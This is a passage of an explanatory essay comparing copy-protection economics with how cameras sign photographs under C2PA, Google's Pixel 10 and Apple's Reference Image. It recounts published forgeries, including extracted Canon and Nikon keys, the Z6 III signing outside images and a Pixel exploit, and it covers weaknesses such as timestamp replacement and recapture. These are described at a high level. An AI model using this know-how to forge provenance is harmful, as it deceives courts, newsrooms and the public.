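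Such growth shows that an industry can prosper alongside piracy, but not why. PC Gamer pointed out that over the same years DRM became harder to break and free-to-play games, which leave nothing to pirate, became popular. The services also use locks. Steam is convenient, but Kaczmarek notes that it ties each game to an account, so the buyer can't copy or resell it, and film streaming relies on Widevine and PlayReady. Zhang's study is stronger evidence because the shops stayed much the same while the locks disappeared. It supports a narrower claim, that a lock that no longer keeps a work from pirates can reduce sales of that work.

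### When removal pays

The attacker's side of the problem comes down to a short calculation. Suppose somebody wants to remove the protection from N items. Each item is worth v to them without its protection. Finding the first way through costs F, which they pay once, and processing each item then costs c. They gain Nv and spend F + Nc, so they come out ahead when Nv is greater than F + Nc. Dividing by N gives the rule:

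v > c + F/N

Removal is profitable when the value per item exceeds the cost per item plus each item's share of the cost of the first break. The following table illustrates this rule with invented numbers, and the first break costs $50,000 in every row.

| Invented case | Number of items | Value per item | Cost per item | Share of first break | Does removal pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new game that many people want | 100,000 copies | $10 | $0.10 | $0.50 | Yes |
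| A confidential report sent to a few people | 20 copies | $100 | $0.10 | $2,500 | No |
| Marked pictures for a small AI training set | 1 million | $0.01 | $0.001 | $0.05 | No |
| Marked pictures for a large AI training set | 100 million | $0.01 | $0.001 | $0.0005 | Yes |

The report is worth ten times as much per copy as the game, but it is safer because so few people have it. The pictures are worth only a cent each, but a large enough collection still justifies the expense. If the builder of the large set then publishes the method, F falls to zero for everyone else. The builder of the small set then gains too, because each picture's value of one cent exceeds the remaining cost of a tenth of a cent.

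A defender can therefore raise c or F, or keep N small. Denuvo kept N small by making crackers start again with each game, until the bypass let them use the same work across the whole catalogue. The bypass cost little money to apply, but c also included the danger to the pirate's computer, just as it includes the risk of a suspended account for anyone copying from Prime Video.

The rule describes people who weigh costs against gains, but game crackers mostly give their work away. Their reward seems to be reputation and the pleasure of winning, so they may accept F when no business would. Denuvo's years of protection depended on few people having the skill, patience and free time to crack it, so one or two more volunteers could change the outcome.

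Whether a lock is worth its fees to a publisher depends partly on how much the game sells. Suppose a game would earn $20 million if nobody pirated it. Without a lock, it would lose about 20%, or $4 million, by Volckmann's estimate. With a lock that lasts six weeks, it would lose 5%, or $1 million, so the lock saves $3 million. If the fees are $500,000 and irritated customers spend $600,000 less, the publisher is still $1.9 million better off. For a game with a twentieth of those sales, the lock would save only $150,000, which wouldn't cover the same fees.

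### Value that fades and value that lasts

Both calculations change with time. In the invented example of the new game, each copy is worth $9.90 to a pirate after processing costs, so a $50,000 break is worthwhile only if at least 5,051 people still want the game. If 100,000 want it at launch and that number halves every three weeks, as revenue does in the arithmetic above, it falls below 5,051 after about thirteen weeks. A later crack is not worth its cost to the pirate and hardly hurts the publisher.

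Copy protection can outlast the sales it was meant to protect. Tom's Hardware points out that a game that still has Denuvo may stop working when the company eventually shuts down its activation servers. The publisher has already earned its money by then, and the remaining harm falls on buyers and on anyone trying to preserve old games.

The Princeton formula gives a very different answer for things that keep their value for decades. Suppose protection lasts two years on average before somebody breaks it. For a game with an L of four and a half weeks, it keeps about 96% of the extra revenue. If the value fades over twenty years instead, the same protection keeps 2/(2+20), or about 9%. An artist's style may stay valuable for a whole career, so a perturbation that lasts two years could be poor protection for a portfolio.

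A photograph's authenticity can matter both immediately and decades later. A forged picture of a battle or a polling station does most of its damage in the first few days, so a signature that nobody can forge for a month would cover that period. But a court or historian may need to rely on a photograph thirty years later, after the camera that signed it has stopped receiving security updates.

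## How a camera signs a photograph

Google's Pixel 10 (2025) and Apple's iPhone 18 Pro (2026) both sign photographs, and people should be able to check the signatures years later. The Pixel signs the finished picture, whereas the iPhone's sensor signs the raw data before any other part of the phone can change it.

### The manifest and the file

The Pixel follows the C2PA standard. Its camera app writes assertions, which are individual statements about the picture, such as how the camera made it. The app gathers the assertions into a claim and signs it. The assertions, claim and signature together make up the manifest. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, calls any hardware or software that does this job a "claim generator".

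One of the assertions, called the hard binding, ties the manifest to the picture. It is a hash of the file's bytes, excluding the manifest, because a hash can't cover itself. C2PA also allows a soft binding, such as a watermark or a fingerprint of the picture's general appearance, which can survive resizing but identifies the picture less exactly.

Cropping the photograph breaks the hard binding. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* explains that newsroom editors constantly crop pictures to fit a page, adjust the exposure and add captions, and that each of these honest changes alters the file's fingerprint. Under C2PA, the editing program writes a second manifest with a hash of the cropped picture and lists the original as an "ingredient". In older guidance for developers, C2PA recommended doing this only at significant moments, such as when the editor exports the finished picture,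 because every signature takes work and may require an online service. The editor can also redact an assertion from the earlier manifest, and the new manifest records the redaction.

The cropped file holds two manifests, but checking software can compare only the newer hash with the picture, because the original pixels are gone. C2PA calls the newer manifest the active manifest and bases trust on the identity of the claim generator that signed it, in this case the editing program. The newspaper therefore has to trust that the program handled the original correctly and described its own changes accurately.

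### Who may sign

C2PA keeps a trust list of the certification authorities that software should accept when it checks Content Credentials. According to C2PA (2025), the official list dates from January 2024, and C2PA maintained it internally for some time. The list is now part of a public conformance programme, and any organisation that runs a certification authority can join the list if it meets C2PA's requirements.

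The conformance programme covers products that create manifests, products that check them, and certificate authorities. A camera maker has to describe how its product generates and stores keys and how it prevents misuse. If the product passes, C2PA adds it to a public list, and a certificate authority on the trust list can issue certificates for it. C2PA says the product may also have to supply evidence, such as an attestation from the device's hardware, each time it requests a certificate.

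Products that pass receive one of two assurance levels. Level 2 requires stricter controls than Level 1, including hardware protection, according to *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, a guide from the certification authority SSL.com. The authority records the level in the certificate, but both levels produce valid signatures, so the difference helps readers only if their software displays it. Widevine, by contrast, enforces its grades by sending lower-quality video to devices with weaker security.

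An assurance level rates how well a product protects its signing process. It doesn't rate the photograph, so a photograph of a staged scene can have a Level 2 signature.

### One certificate for each photograph

The Pixel 10 was the first device to reach the higher level, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*. Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, describe Google's design. The phone's Titan M2 security chip creates a key pair for the flood picture and keeps the private key inside. The phone then sends one of Google's certification authorities an attestation, which shows that:

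- the phone is a genuine device that started up securely into an approved version of Android;
- its software received its last security patches at a particular date;
- the app requesting the certificate is one that Google has registered;
- the chip itself created the private key.

If these checks succeed, the authority issues a certificate for the public key. Extracting the private key from the chip would be very difficult. The Titan M2 holds the top grade for resistance to attack under Common Criteria, an international scheme for testing security products.

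Google uses each key and certificate for exactly one photograph, so that nobody can use the keys to link a phone's pictures. The simplest design would give each phone one key for all its pictures. If the photographer then posted a holiday picture under their own name and the flood picture anonymously, the matching public keys would reveal that the same phone took both. Google's certificate authorities also don't ask for a user account. The attestation shows what kind of device and app is making the request but not who owns the device, and Google's policy forbids the authorities from logging information, such as internet addresses, that could tie a certificate to a user.

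Certificates expire, often long before a photograph stops mattering. Suppose the certificate for the flood picture expires in December and a court examines the picture the following June. The signature still matches, but the court can't tell whether the phone signed the picture before the certificate expired or somebody obtained the old key later and signed a fake. A trusted timestamp solves this problem because a timestamping service signs a statement that the signature existed at 14:07. The court then knows the signature was made before the expiry date, and software can keep validating it indefinitely.

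Timestamps normally require a connection to a server, which the photographer in a flood may not have, but the Pixel can issue its own. It keeps a clock in a secure part of the phone, separate from the Android clock that the user can change, and synchronises it when the phone is online. Lynch and Hanna say the clock remains reliable offline as long as the phone stays switched on.

The Pixel's camera app automatically signs every JPEG photograph it takes. If the photographer then crops the picture in Google Photos, that program adds a new manifest. Google Photos adds credentials to an unsigned picture only when somebody edits it with AI tools, so cropping an old holiday picture leaves it unsigned.

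### Apple's case for signing earlier

The chip protects the Pixel's key, but it signs whatever the camera app gives it. In a technical description of Reference Image, Apple (2026) argues that a design of this kind lets an attacker interfere before the picture is signed, either by feeding false pixel data into the connection between the sensor and the rest of the phone or by taking over the operating system and altering the picture. Google engineers Lynch and Hanna accept part of this point, writing that the security of any claim depends on the integrity of the app and the operating system.

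Signing the sensor's output solves only part of the problem, because software still has to turn that output into a picture. Each point on a typical colour sensor measures only one colour, and software estimates the missing ones from neighbouring points, a step known as demosaicing. Software also corrects for the lens, which tends to leave corners darker. Whoever does this processing could change what the picture shows. Apple's approach is to make a signed "digital negative" on the phone and then develop it somewhere outsiders can inspect the process.

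To make the negative, the photographer switches the camera to Reference mode, which restarts the sensor in a state where its own software can't modify the pixels. The photographer takes the picture at 14:07, and the sensor immediately signs the raw data. Sam Gregory of the human rights group WITNESS, whom Apple briefed before the launch, explains in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026) that each sensor generates its own key on the factory line and never releases the private half, and that Apple certifies the public half. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor in the phone, signs a few details that come from outside the sensor, such as the focal length and the limits of the digital zoom. These details can't change the pixel data.

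Apple establishes the time of capture with signed tokens from its timestamp service instead of relying on the phone's clock. The phone requests a token every 15 minutes on average and keeps the latest one. Nobody could have had that token before Apple issued it, so a photograph that includes it must have been taken later. After the capture, the phone requests another token, which sets the latest possible time. If the tokens are from 13:58 and 14:08, the photographer can prove that the picture was taken between those times.

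TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026) reports that an offline phone can add the later token when it reconnects. This widens the window, so a photographer who loses signal at 9 a.m. and regains it at 6 p.m. can prove only that the picture was taken some time that day. The Pixel would give a more precise time, but a reader would have to trust the clock inside the phone. Apple criticises earlier systems for taking the time from the general operating system, but that criticism does not apply to the Pixel, which uses a separate clock.

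### Developing the negative

The negative stays on the phone unless the photographer decides to develop it, in which case the phone sends it to Private Cloud Compute, Apple servers designed so that nobody, including Apple's staff, can see the data they process. According to TechSpot, the servers check the signatures from the sensor and the Secure Enclave, confirm that both parts belong to the same iPhone and that the software handling the image is approved, and then produce a JPEG. *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Apple as saying that outside experts can examine the servers' software and verify that it doesn't alter the scene.

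Apple's signing service then signs the JPEG, which is now the reference image. The signature combines RSA with the quantum-resistant ML-DSA, so a weakness in one should not be enough to forge it. The phone moves the negative to the deleted photos and erases it after 30 days unless the photographer restores it. Once it is erased, the photographer can no longer ask for the raw data to be examined again, and the only proof is Apple's signature.

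Apple signs every reference image with the same private key. Anyone who obtained that key could make any picture look like a genuine capture, much as the leaked HDCP master key let anyone create valid device keys. But the key is in a much safer place, because a service that Apple runs holds it, whereas the secrets that unlocked DVDs and Blu-ray discs were in players that customers owned. An iPhone contains only its own keys, so someone who takes one apart and extracts them should be able to forge pictures from that phone alone, unless the same method works on every phone of that model.

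### Withdrawing trust in a photograph

Apple expects some failures and can revoke a single photograph, or every photograph from one sensor if a series of them drifts too far from what the hardware should produce. Its servers give each image a confidence score based on whether the data has the physical characteristics Apple expects from its sensors. Gregory explains that an AI model does the scoring and that Apple keeps its workings private because publishing them would help attackers. The score is probabilistic, unlike a signature check, so Apple could in principle revoke genuine photographs from a faulty sensor.

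This kind of revocation is more powerful than Blu-ray's blacklist, which protected only discs made afterwards. Apple can withdraw its approval of photographs already in circulation, provided that the program displaying them checks for revocations. The withdrawal still comes too late for readers who believed a forged picture when it first appeared.

Revocation is also in tension with privacy. Apple says an outside observer must not be able to tell whether any two reference images came from the same device, and the images carry no public credential for the photographer. But to revoke everything from one sensor, Apple's system must have some private way to link that sensor to its pictures. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reported that developers raised the related objection that the anonymity guarantee depends on Apple's cloud. Google's design goes further in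 separating photographs from one another, but this seems to limit revocation. Revoking one of its certificates affects one picture, and Lynch and Hanna describe no way to revoke everything from a Pixel that somebody has tampered with.

Apple's feature also reaches fewer people. It works only with the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. Apple said it would not be available in China at launch because of regulatory requirements. In the EU, people could develop and view reference images at launch but not capture them. Hany Farid, a longtime deepfake expert, told Axios in *Apple bets on "ambient AI" without the always-recording baggage* (2026) that adoption would take time because people need a new phone and must choose to use the mode.

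### Recording edits or keeping the original

Apple objects more broadly that C2PA's record of edits is vulnerable at every step and that a viewer can't detect a failure. The cropped flood picture shows why this is a serious objection. Only the last manifest has a hash that matches the picture, so a compromised editing program could replace the water with dry road, describe the change as a crop and sign a manifest that passes every check. The Pixel's chip can't prevent this, because the change happens after the phone signs the picture. A newspaper could protect itself by asking for the signed original.

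Apple's other complaint is that C2PA can endanger photographers by tying pictures to a public identity. This applies to some uses of the standard but not to the Pixel's. Apple also wrote that it believed no other commercially available system met its requirements, which it had chosen itself.

A strong argument for C2PA is that news photographs need editing. A reference image does not directly prove anything about the cropped version in the newspaper. A reader has to compare the two and judge whether the differences matter, which is easy for a crop and harder for subtle changes to a crowd. A C2PA record lists the edits, and software can check the list.

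The original may also contain something that should stay private. If the photographer blurs the face of a looter or a frightened child before publication, sharing the original as proof would reveal the face. Under C2PA, the editing program can record that someone blurred part of the picture, and the newspaper can publish that record without publishing the original.

Another argument for C2PA is that labelling only AI-made pictures can mislead people. Lynch and Hanna cite research showing that people then wrongly assume unlabelled pictures are not AI-made, which researchers call the implied truth effect. Google would rather divide pictures into those with verifiable proof of how they were made and those without. Adobe Research similarly prefers tools that show where a picture came from and how it was changed over tools that label it "real". Under Google's division, readers may still come to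 distrust genuine pictures that have no proof, a problem that Young and colleagues raised.

C2PA is also open to many companies. A newspaper can receive signed pictures from different makes of camera, check them with one program and look up the products on a public list. In Apple's design, one company makes the sensor, runs the servers and issues the signature. That makes the system more consistent and perhaps more secure, but readers must trust that company alone and have no alternative if that trust fails.

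| | Pixel 10 | Apple Reference Image |
|---|---|---|
| Where the phone signs | In the security chip, after the camera app has processed the picture | In the sensor, before processing; Apple's servers sign the developed picture |
| What a reader must trust | The chip, Android, the camera app, Google's certification authority and any later editing program | The sensor, the Secure Enclave, Apple's servers and its signing key |
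| What a reader learns | How the picture began and which edits later programs recorded | What the sensor captured, for comparison with the published picture |
| Time of capture | A single time from a protected clock on the phone | A range between two times set by Apple's servers |
| Privacy | A new key for every picture; no user account | One Apple signature for all pictures; the original shows whatever the photographer later removed |
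| Revocation | One certificate covers one picture | Single pictures or everything from one sensor |

The two approaches are compatible, since a camera could sign at the sensor and still record later edits in a C2PA manifest. Lynch and Hanna say that Google is working with C2PA on future assurance levels that would move protection deeper into the hardware. The next level might therefore answer Apple's objection to signing after processing, but it would not answer the objection about editing programs, which run on other people's computers.

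### What a valid signature claims

If the newspaper receives the Pixel's original file and the signature is valid, the editor knows that nobody has changed the file since the phone signed it, that the signature existed at the time given, and that the key belonged to a product C2PA had accepted at the assurance level in the certificate. The camera app supplies the assertions in the manifest, so they are as reliable as the app. If the newspaper receives the cropped version, the valid signature belongs to the editing program, and the editor is relying on that program's assertions as well.

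With the iPhone's reference image, the editor knows that Apple's servers developed the picture from data signed by the sensor and Secure Enclave of one phone, and that the capture happened between the two timestamps. If the software checks for revocations, the editor also knows that Apple has not withdrawn the picture. These conclusions assume that nobody has bypassed the protections, as attackers already have on some signing cameras.

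Neither signature identifies the photographer or provides any information about unsigned pictures. C2PA defines authenticity as a set of facts that software can verify "as not having been tampered with", which is narrower than the everyday meaning. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy Identity and Trust in C2PA* notes that C2PA does not look for signs of deepfakes or check facts, although its purpose is to signal trustworthiness. Readers who see a badge on a photograph could easily conclude more than the signature supports.

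Recapture, in which a camera signs a genuine photograph of a fake on a screen, exploits this difference. Gregory notes that Apple's technical description does not specify whether its fraud analysis checks for recapture, although specialist camera apps have done so for some time. Apple's sensor signature can't detect recapture by itself, because the sensor really does record the light coming from the screen.

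Sony's service for professional cameras helps to verify that a camera photographed a real, three-dimensional subject and not a flat image on a screen. According to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, the camera records information for this check at the moment of capture. The photographer can later upload the picture and receive a Camera Verify report, with a web address to share with clients or on social media. The report can show the result of the check, the date and time, and information about the photographer. Some items are compulsory, but the photographer chooses which others to include, and can share the editing history without revealing the original picture.

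In December 2026 the service covered still photographs but not video. The camera needs a $24.99 annual licence to sign photographs, and photographers who want more than an occasional report pay a monthly fee as well. These costs are small for a news agency but may discourage a freelancer who rarely has to prove that a photograph is authentic.

The three-dimensional check makes recapture harder, but it can't establish whether a picture is honest. An honest photograph may have a flat subject, such as a painting or a printed document, while a staged scene with actors and real objects has depth and should pass. Sony states that Camera Verify does not verify whether claims about what a photograph shows are true. If the caption on the flood picture names the wrong town, the scene and the signature are still genuine.

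## Forged camera signatures

Since 2010, researchers have publicly forged pictures from four camera systems, and widely used checking software accepted the fakes each time. In 2010 and 2011 they copied secret keys out of cameras, much as attackers had copied keys out of Blu-ray players. In 2025 and 2026 they left the keys inside the device and got it to sign the fakes.

### Keys copied from Canon and Nikon cameras

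In the 2000s Canon and Nikon both offered a way to verify pictures from some of their cameras. The camera added authentication data to each picture as it was taken, and a program could later test whether anyone had altered the picture. *Nikon Image Authentication System* (Katalov, 2011), a blog post from the Russian forensic software company ElcomSoft, lists the intended users as police, government agencies, insurers, businesses and news organisations.

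ElcomSoft, which US prosecutors had once charged over a program that unlocked e-books, broke both Canon's and Nikon's systems. On 30 November 2010, ElcomSoft (2010) announced that its researchers had extracted secret keys from Canon cameras and used them to sign manipulated images, which Canon's own verification kit accepted as original. On 28 April 2011 the company announced the same result for Nikon, and Katalov named nine affected models. ElcomSoft sells forensic tools and had a commercial interest in the publicity, but it also posted the fakes online, where anyone with the manufacturers' software could repeat the test.

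The weakness in both systems was key storage. Nikon's cameras used RSA signatures, but an attacker could forge them without breaking RSA because the private key was in the customer's camera, which did not protect it well enough. Katalov wrote that the extracted key undermined the signatures of every current Nikon model with the feature. This was a class break like DeCSS, and it affected more models than a leaked Blu-ray key, which belonged to one model of player.

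On 30 August 2007, IPA, Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency, certified the security of a Canon system built around the EOS-1D Mark III. The certification was at the second lowest of the seven levels of Common Criteria, the scheme under which Google's Titan M2 chip later earned a top grade. ElcomSoft's announcement doesn't mention the Mark III, but it covers every Canon camera with the feature made before the announcement, including the newer Mark IV. IPA withdrew the certification on 1 July 2011, seven months after the announcement, and referred readers to Canon's advisory about the vulnerability. The certified camera was therefore almost certainly among those affected.

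Neither manufacturer had an easy way to recover. According to Katalov, Nikon would have had to redesign how its cameras stored the key, create a new key, and withdraw the old one through an update to the verification software. He reported that Nikon sent only a standard reply about contacting a dealer. Software cannot distinguish a camera's signature from one ElcomSoft made with the same key, so withdrawing the key would also have removed the proof of authenticity from every genuine picture signed with it.

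### A camera that signed another camera's picture

Nikon tried again on 27 August 2025, when an update added C2PA credentials to its Z6 III camera. Nikon said the aim was to protect people and companies from the effects of falsified images. The service was still a trial version, but any owner could request a certificate.

Within days the photographer Adam Horshack showed that the camera would sign a picture it had not taken. Without touching the cryptography, he used an ordinary function that accepted image data from outside the camera and treated the result as a new photograph. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* reported that the signed picture passed the online checker of the Content Authenticity Initiative, the industry group that promotes Content Credentials. Approved Blu-ray players had a similar flaw in 2006, when users could take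 perfect screenshots of a film without breaking its encryption.

Horshack's first fake was a photograph of a screen. A few weeks later he got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. Its colours were badly off, which he blamed on his own unfinished work, but it was an exact digital copy of the AI image, so a check for signs of a photographed screen would have found none.

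Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September, eight days after the launch, and Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025) published Nikon's suspension notice the next day. The company also switched off its online verification for all its cameras, according to heise online's *Photo news*. Owners could not get new certificates during the suspension, but cameras that already had one could keep signing as long as their owners did not connect them to Nikon's online service.

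### Revocation that few programs check

Nikon could revoke the certificates it had issued, an option it had lacked in 2011. It emailed registered users to say that it would invalidate all the certificates. Pictures signed with them could no longer serve as proof of provenance.

Sources disagree about when Nikon revoked the certificates. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), an independent security analysis of C2PA, gives November 2025. But Nikon sent its email, reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*, in the third week of September. Within days, PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* reported that Horshack's fakes already failed when he forced the software to check for revoked certificates. September 2025 is therefore the better date. It also fits the security analysis itself, which is dated 23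 April 2026 and describes a program accepting one of the fakes more than six months after the revocation.

The revocation affected everyone who had used the service, including photographers who had taken genuine signed pictures with a Z6 III in early September. When the Blu-ray authority revoked a player's keys, the owner could install an update and continue watching, but these photographers could not retake their pictures. In other cases, a maker might exempt pictures signed before an attack became possible, if trustworthy timestamps identified them. Nikon could not do this because the flaw had existed since the service launched.

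Most readers would not have noticed the revocation, because the common checking programs did not look for it unless the user changed a setting. Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could, and asked the maintainers of one popular program to turn the check on by default. More than six months after the revocation, Golaszewski and colleagues ran one of the fakes through two programs that C2PA's conformance programme had approved. Adobe's program accepted the signature and the other rejected it, but neither reported that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

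C2PA made checking whether a certificate has been revoked optional to protect privacy. The only method it allows is for the reader's program to query an online service about a particular certificate, which reveals to the service that somebody is looking at that photograph. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that C2PA should instead use a method it forbids, in which the program downloads a list of all revoked certificates and searches it privately. They consider the check essential, since without it a forger can keep using a key known to be compromised.

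Blu-ray handled revocation better in one respect. Each new disc carried the blacklist, and a revoked player could not play the disc, so the studios that wanted revocation could also enforce it. A camera maker can only publish a revocation and rely on the reader's software to enforce it. The company that wrote the software loses little if the software doesn't.

Camera makers are still adopting the standard. In May 2026 Canon, whose first system had failed sixteen years earlier, introduced a C2PA system for news organisations that use its EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II cameras (Canon 2026). The system issues certificates, adds trusted timestamps and checks a picture's history. Certificates should allow Canon to withdraw trust from a compromised camera, provided that other companies' programs check whether a certificate has been revoked.

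### Fakes signed inside the security chip

The next forgery involved the Pixel Camera app, which had received Assurance Level 2 under the C2PA programme. When the app received this rating, Lynch and Hanna described it as the highest then defined and said that, among mobile apps, only those on Android could reach it. The security researcher David Buchanan chose the app because of its rating.

Buchanan's *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (25 August 2026) includes an AI-generated image that checking software identified as an unedited photograph from the Pixel Camera app. Buchanan also posted a fake video that YouTube labelled as captured with a camera.

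The private key never left the Titan M2 chip, but somebody who controls the operating system can make the chip sign anything. Attestation is supposed to prevent this. However, an attacker who breaks into the phone through a security flaw doesn't have to change anything attestation covers. Google's servers then issue the certificate as they would for a healthy phone.

Buchanan described two kinds of break-in. One uses flaws in the phone's software and works until Google fixes them. At the time of publication, it worked on fully updated Pixel phones, and Buchanan tested it on the Pixel 8a and 9a. The argument should also hold for the Pixel 10, whose chip also has to trust the operating system. The other kind uses cheap physical interference with the phone's hardware, and Buchanan concluded that no update could realistically fix this on phones already sold.

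Buchanan's evidence for that last conclusion is mixed. The physical attack also worked on an inexpensive Samsung phone until a security update turned on an extra protection, so software can block at least some attacks on hardware. Buchanan accepts that such defences are possible in theory but doubts they will be enough in practice.

A year earlier, Google (2025) had acknowledged part of the problem, writing that its security claims depend on owners keeping the app and the operating system up to date. That caveat does not cover flaws that Google has yet to fix, and a forger who owns the phone can wait for the next such flaw.

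Buchanan says that the companies had at least 90 days' notice. The only visible response was that the camera label disappeared from the YouTube video on the day of publication. Buchanan assumed that somebody at Google had removed it by hand, and linked to another video. Neither Google nor C2PA appears to have replied in public. About a week later, *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* (Sood, 2026) reported that Google had extended Content Credentials to its Messages app. Google tells users that credentials do not show whether a photograph is real or fake. That warning is sensible but doesn't cover this case, where the only thing the credential recorded, that a camera had taken the picture, was false.

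Google's privacy design makes forgeries harder to contain, because revoking the certificate of one known fake doesn't invalidate other fakes from the same phone. Google could refuse new certificates to phones that lack the latest updates, but a forger exploiting an undisclosed flaw would still get them.

Protecting streamed films prepared the industry to keep decrypted video inside protected hardware, but camera makers also need to keep false pictures out. Apple addresses this directly by signing at the sensor, and it lists resistance to a software takeover of the phone among its requirements. Buchanan, writing before the launch, expected that Apple's control over the whole device would give it a significant advantage and might push attackers towards photographing screens.

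### An independent analysis of the standard

Golaszewski and colleagues, a team from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, the US National Security Agency and a forensics company, looked for weaknesses in the C2PA rules themselves. They studied version 2.2 of the specification, several checking programs and an early version of the conformance programme. They also used formal methods, modelling the protocol mathematically and searching the model for ways an attacker could deceive the participants. Nobody outside the coalition had done this before.

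The formal analysis found that nothing in the data the camera signs refers to the trusted timestamp, so somebody can replace the timestamp and the checking program will show the new date without a warning. An honest timestamp service certifies only the current time, so a replacement should make a picture look newer than it is. Somebody could then present an old photograph of a flood as evidence of this week's flood. A replacement could also cast doubt on a genuine picture by making its signature appear to date from after the certificate expired.

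C2PA allows programs to exclude some data from the hash so that people can remove it later, for example to hide where a photographer lives. The Pixel 10 Pro excludes the location. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in a Pixel photograph, and an approved checking program displayed the false location without a warning. They recommend covering the whole file with the hash and using additional signatures for legitimate removals.

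Credentials also expire. A picture from a pilot project run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. US law requires election officials to keep some records for 22 months. Timestamps are meant to solve this problem, but C2PA makes them optional.

Golaszewski and colleagues trace some of these problems to the conformance programme. They found that it relies largely on what companies report about their own products, without examining the source code, and sets no security requirements for programs that check pictures. That helps explain how two approved programs could disagree about the same Nikon picture. A stricter programme would have helped, but independent evaluation has limits too, as the certified Canon camera showed.

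C2PA has responded to a few of the criticisms. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026, adopted some of their suggestions, but version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their remaining concerns. Young and colleagues explain that since version 2.3 a device can obtain a certificate that reflects how secure it was when it signed a picture offline. They want programs that check signatures to use this information to warn readers against relying too heavily on weakly protected ones, but in February 2026 there was no guidance on how to display it. Buchanan's forgery exposes a gap in this plan, because the certificate reflects what the device reports about its own security, and Buchanan's phones passed that test.

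The paper concludes that C2PA fails to achieve any of its security goals. The same team gives a milder verdict in an undated talk abstract published by UMBC, which says that C2PA achieves its limited goal of making changes to the record detectable, but that this isn't enough to verify provenance. The two statements differ mainly over revocation. Nobody has shown a way to alter a signed statement without breaking the signature. But if a program accepts revoked certificates, an attacker with a compromised key can discard the old record and sign a new one without the reader being able to tell.

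Golaszewski and colleagues found fault with the way C2PA combines cryptographic algorithms, but not with the algorithms themselves. In December 2026, Matishak and Martin reported a warning from US agencies that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some of the algorithms now in use. A forger who could break a signature algorithm would not need a camera, but the record so far suggests that forgers have easier options.

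### Photographing the fake

Recapture, or photographing an existing image with a signing camera, doesn't require any flaw in the camera. It is like copying a film by pointing a camera at a cinema screen, and signing closer to the sensor does not prevent it. InfoQ reported that developers raised this objection to Apple's Reference Image as soon as Apple published the design.

Film studios can tolerate re-recording because they still have a better copy to sell. A forger who photographs a fake image with a signing camera also loses some quality, but the loss matters much less. People expect news pictures to be blurred or badly lit and often view them on a small screen, and the signature on a slightly soft picture is as valid as any other. Recapture is therefore a more serious weakness for signatures than re-recording is for copy protection.

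Gregory calls recapture a common attack. Existing defences, such as Sony's depth check, look for signs of a flat surface or a screen. Apple's test for sensors whose output drifts would probably miss recapture, because the sensor is working normally.

If a check for flatness runs on the forger's own device or on a public website, the forger can also adjust the scene and try again until a picture passes. A check on the maker's server reveals less, and the maker can limit the number of attempts.

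The signed time helps investigators because a forger who recaptures a fake picture of an explosion has to do it around the time of the explosion, when other people may be photographing the same street. An editor can also ask for the frames taken just before and after, which the forger would have to fake consistently. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) recommends this kind of comparison. A conflict between the picture and its signed history gives a reviewer a specific reason to investigate, although a signature cannot reveal events that nobody recorded.

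### Who would pay for a forgery

The rule for when removing a lock is worthwhile, v > c + F/N, also applies to forgery if v is the value of each fake and N is the number of fakes. Piracy usually involves a small v and an enormous N, but forgery can be worthwhile even for a single fake if v is large enough.

If finding a way to forge a phone's signature cost $50,000 and each fake after that cost $100, someone who made one fake to support a false $5,000 insurance claim would lose money. A ring that filed twenty such claims would spend $52,000 and collect $100,000. A government that valued a false picture of a massacre at $1 million would gain far more than it spent, even if it made only one fake. So might a trader who could profit from a false picture of a burning refinery, or a defendant facing a long prison sentence.

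If a small forger can follow a published method with a $500 phone, the cost of the insurance fraud falls from $50,100 to $600, and a single false claim is profitable. The published software flaws that Buchanan discusses help people with little money until Google repairs them. Buchanan also points out that governments and phone forensics companies can afford to collect flaws that nobody else knows about. These organizations are among the forgers with the most to gain.

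Rich forgers also have good reason to keep an extracted key secret. SlySoft held back a Blu-ray key until it was needed, but once the company used it, the authority could tell that somebody had broken a player. A forged photograph looks like any other signed photograph, so nobody knows there is a certificate to revoke unless someone proves that the scene is false. Katalov similarly noted in 2011 that if a small company could extract Nikon's key, others might already have done so.

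Breaking a film's copy protection once is enough, because one copy can supply everybody. A forger too needs only one success, because a single false picture can start a riot, move a market or convict someone, and the damage may be permanent by the time experts have examined it. Each proven forgery also gives people a way to dispute genuine pictures. Someone incriminated by a signed photograph can cite the forged picture of the pug in the cockpit and ask why the court should trust this signature.

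All four known cases were demonstrations that the researchers announced themselves, and none involved a criminal or a government deceiving anyone. The simpler explanation is that few readers check signatures, so a signed fake has little advantage over an unsigned one, though the best forgeries may also remain undiscovered. That advantage will grow if courts, insurers and newspapers begin to rely on credentials. Golaszewski and colleagues advise against using C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence, the uses for which a forger would pay most.

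### How much a valid signature proves

Signatures can still be useful evidence when some are forged. Suppose half of 2,000 photographs are genuine and half are fake, so a reader who knows nothing else should give any one of them a 50% chance of being genuine. Suppose also that 30% of the genuine photographs carry valid credentials, because most cameras don't sign. Perhaps 0.3% of the fakes carry them if forging is hard, and that figure might rise to 3% if a class break makes it easier.

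| | Forging is hard | Forging is easier |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine photographs with a valid credential | 300 | 300 |
| Fakes with a valid credential | 3 | 30 |
| Chance that a photograph with a credential is genuine | 300 of 303, or 99% | 300 of 330, or 91% |
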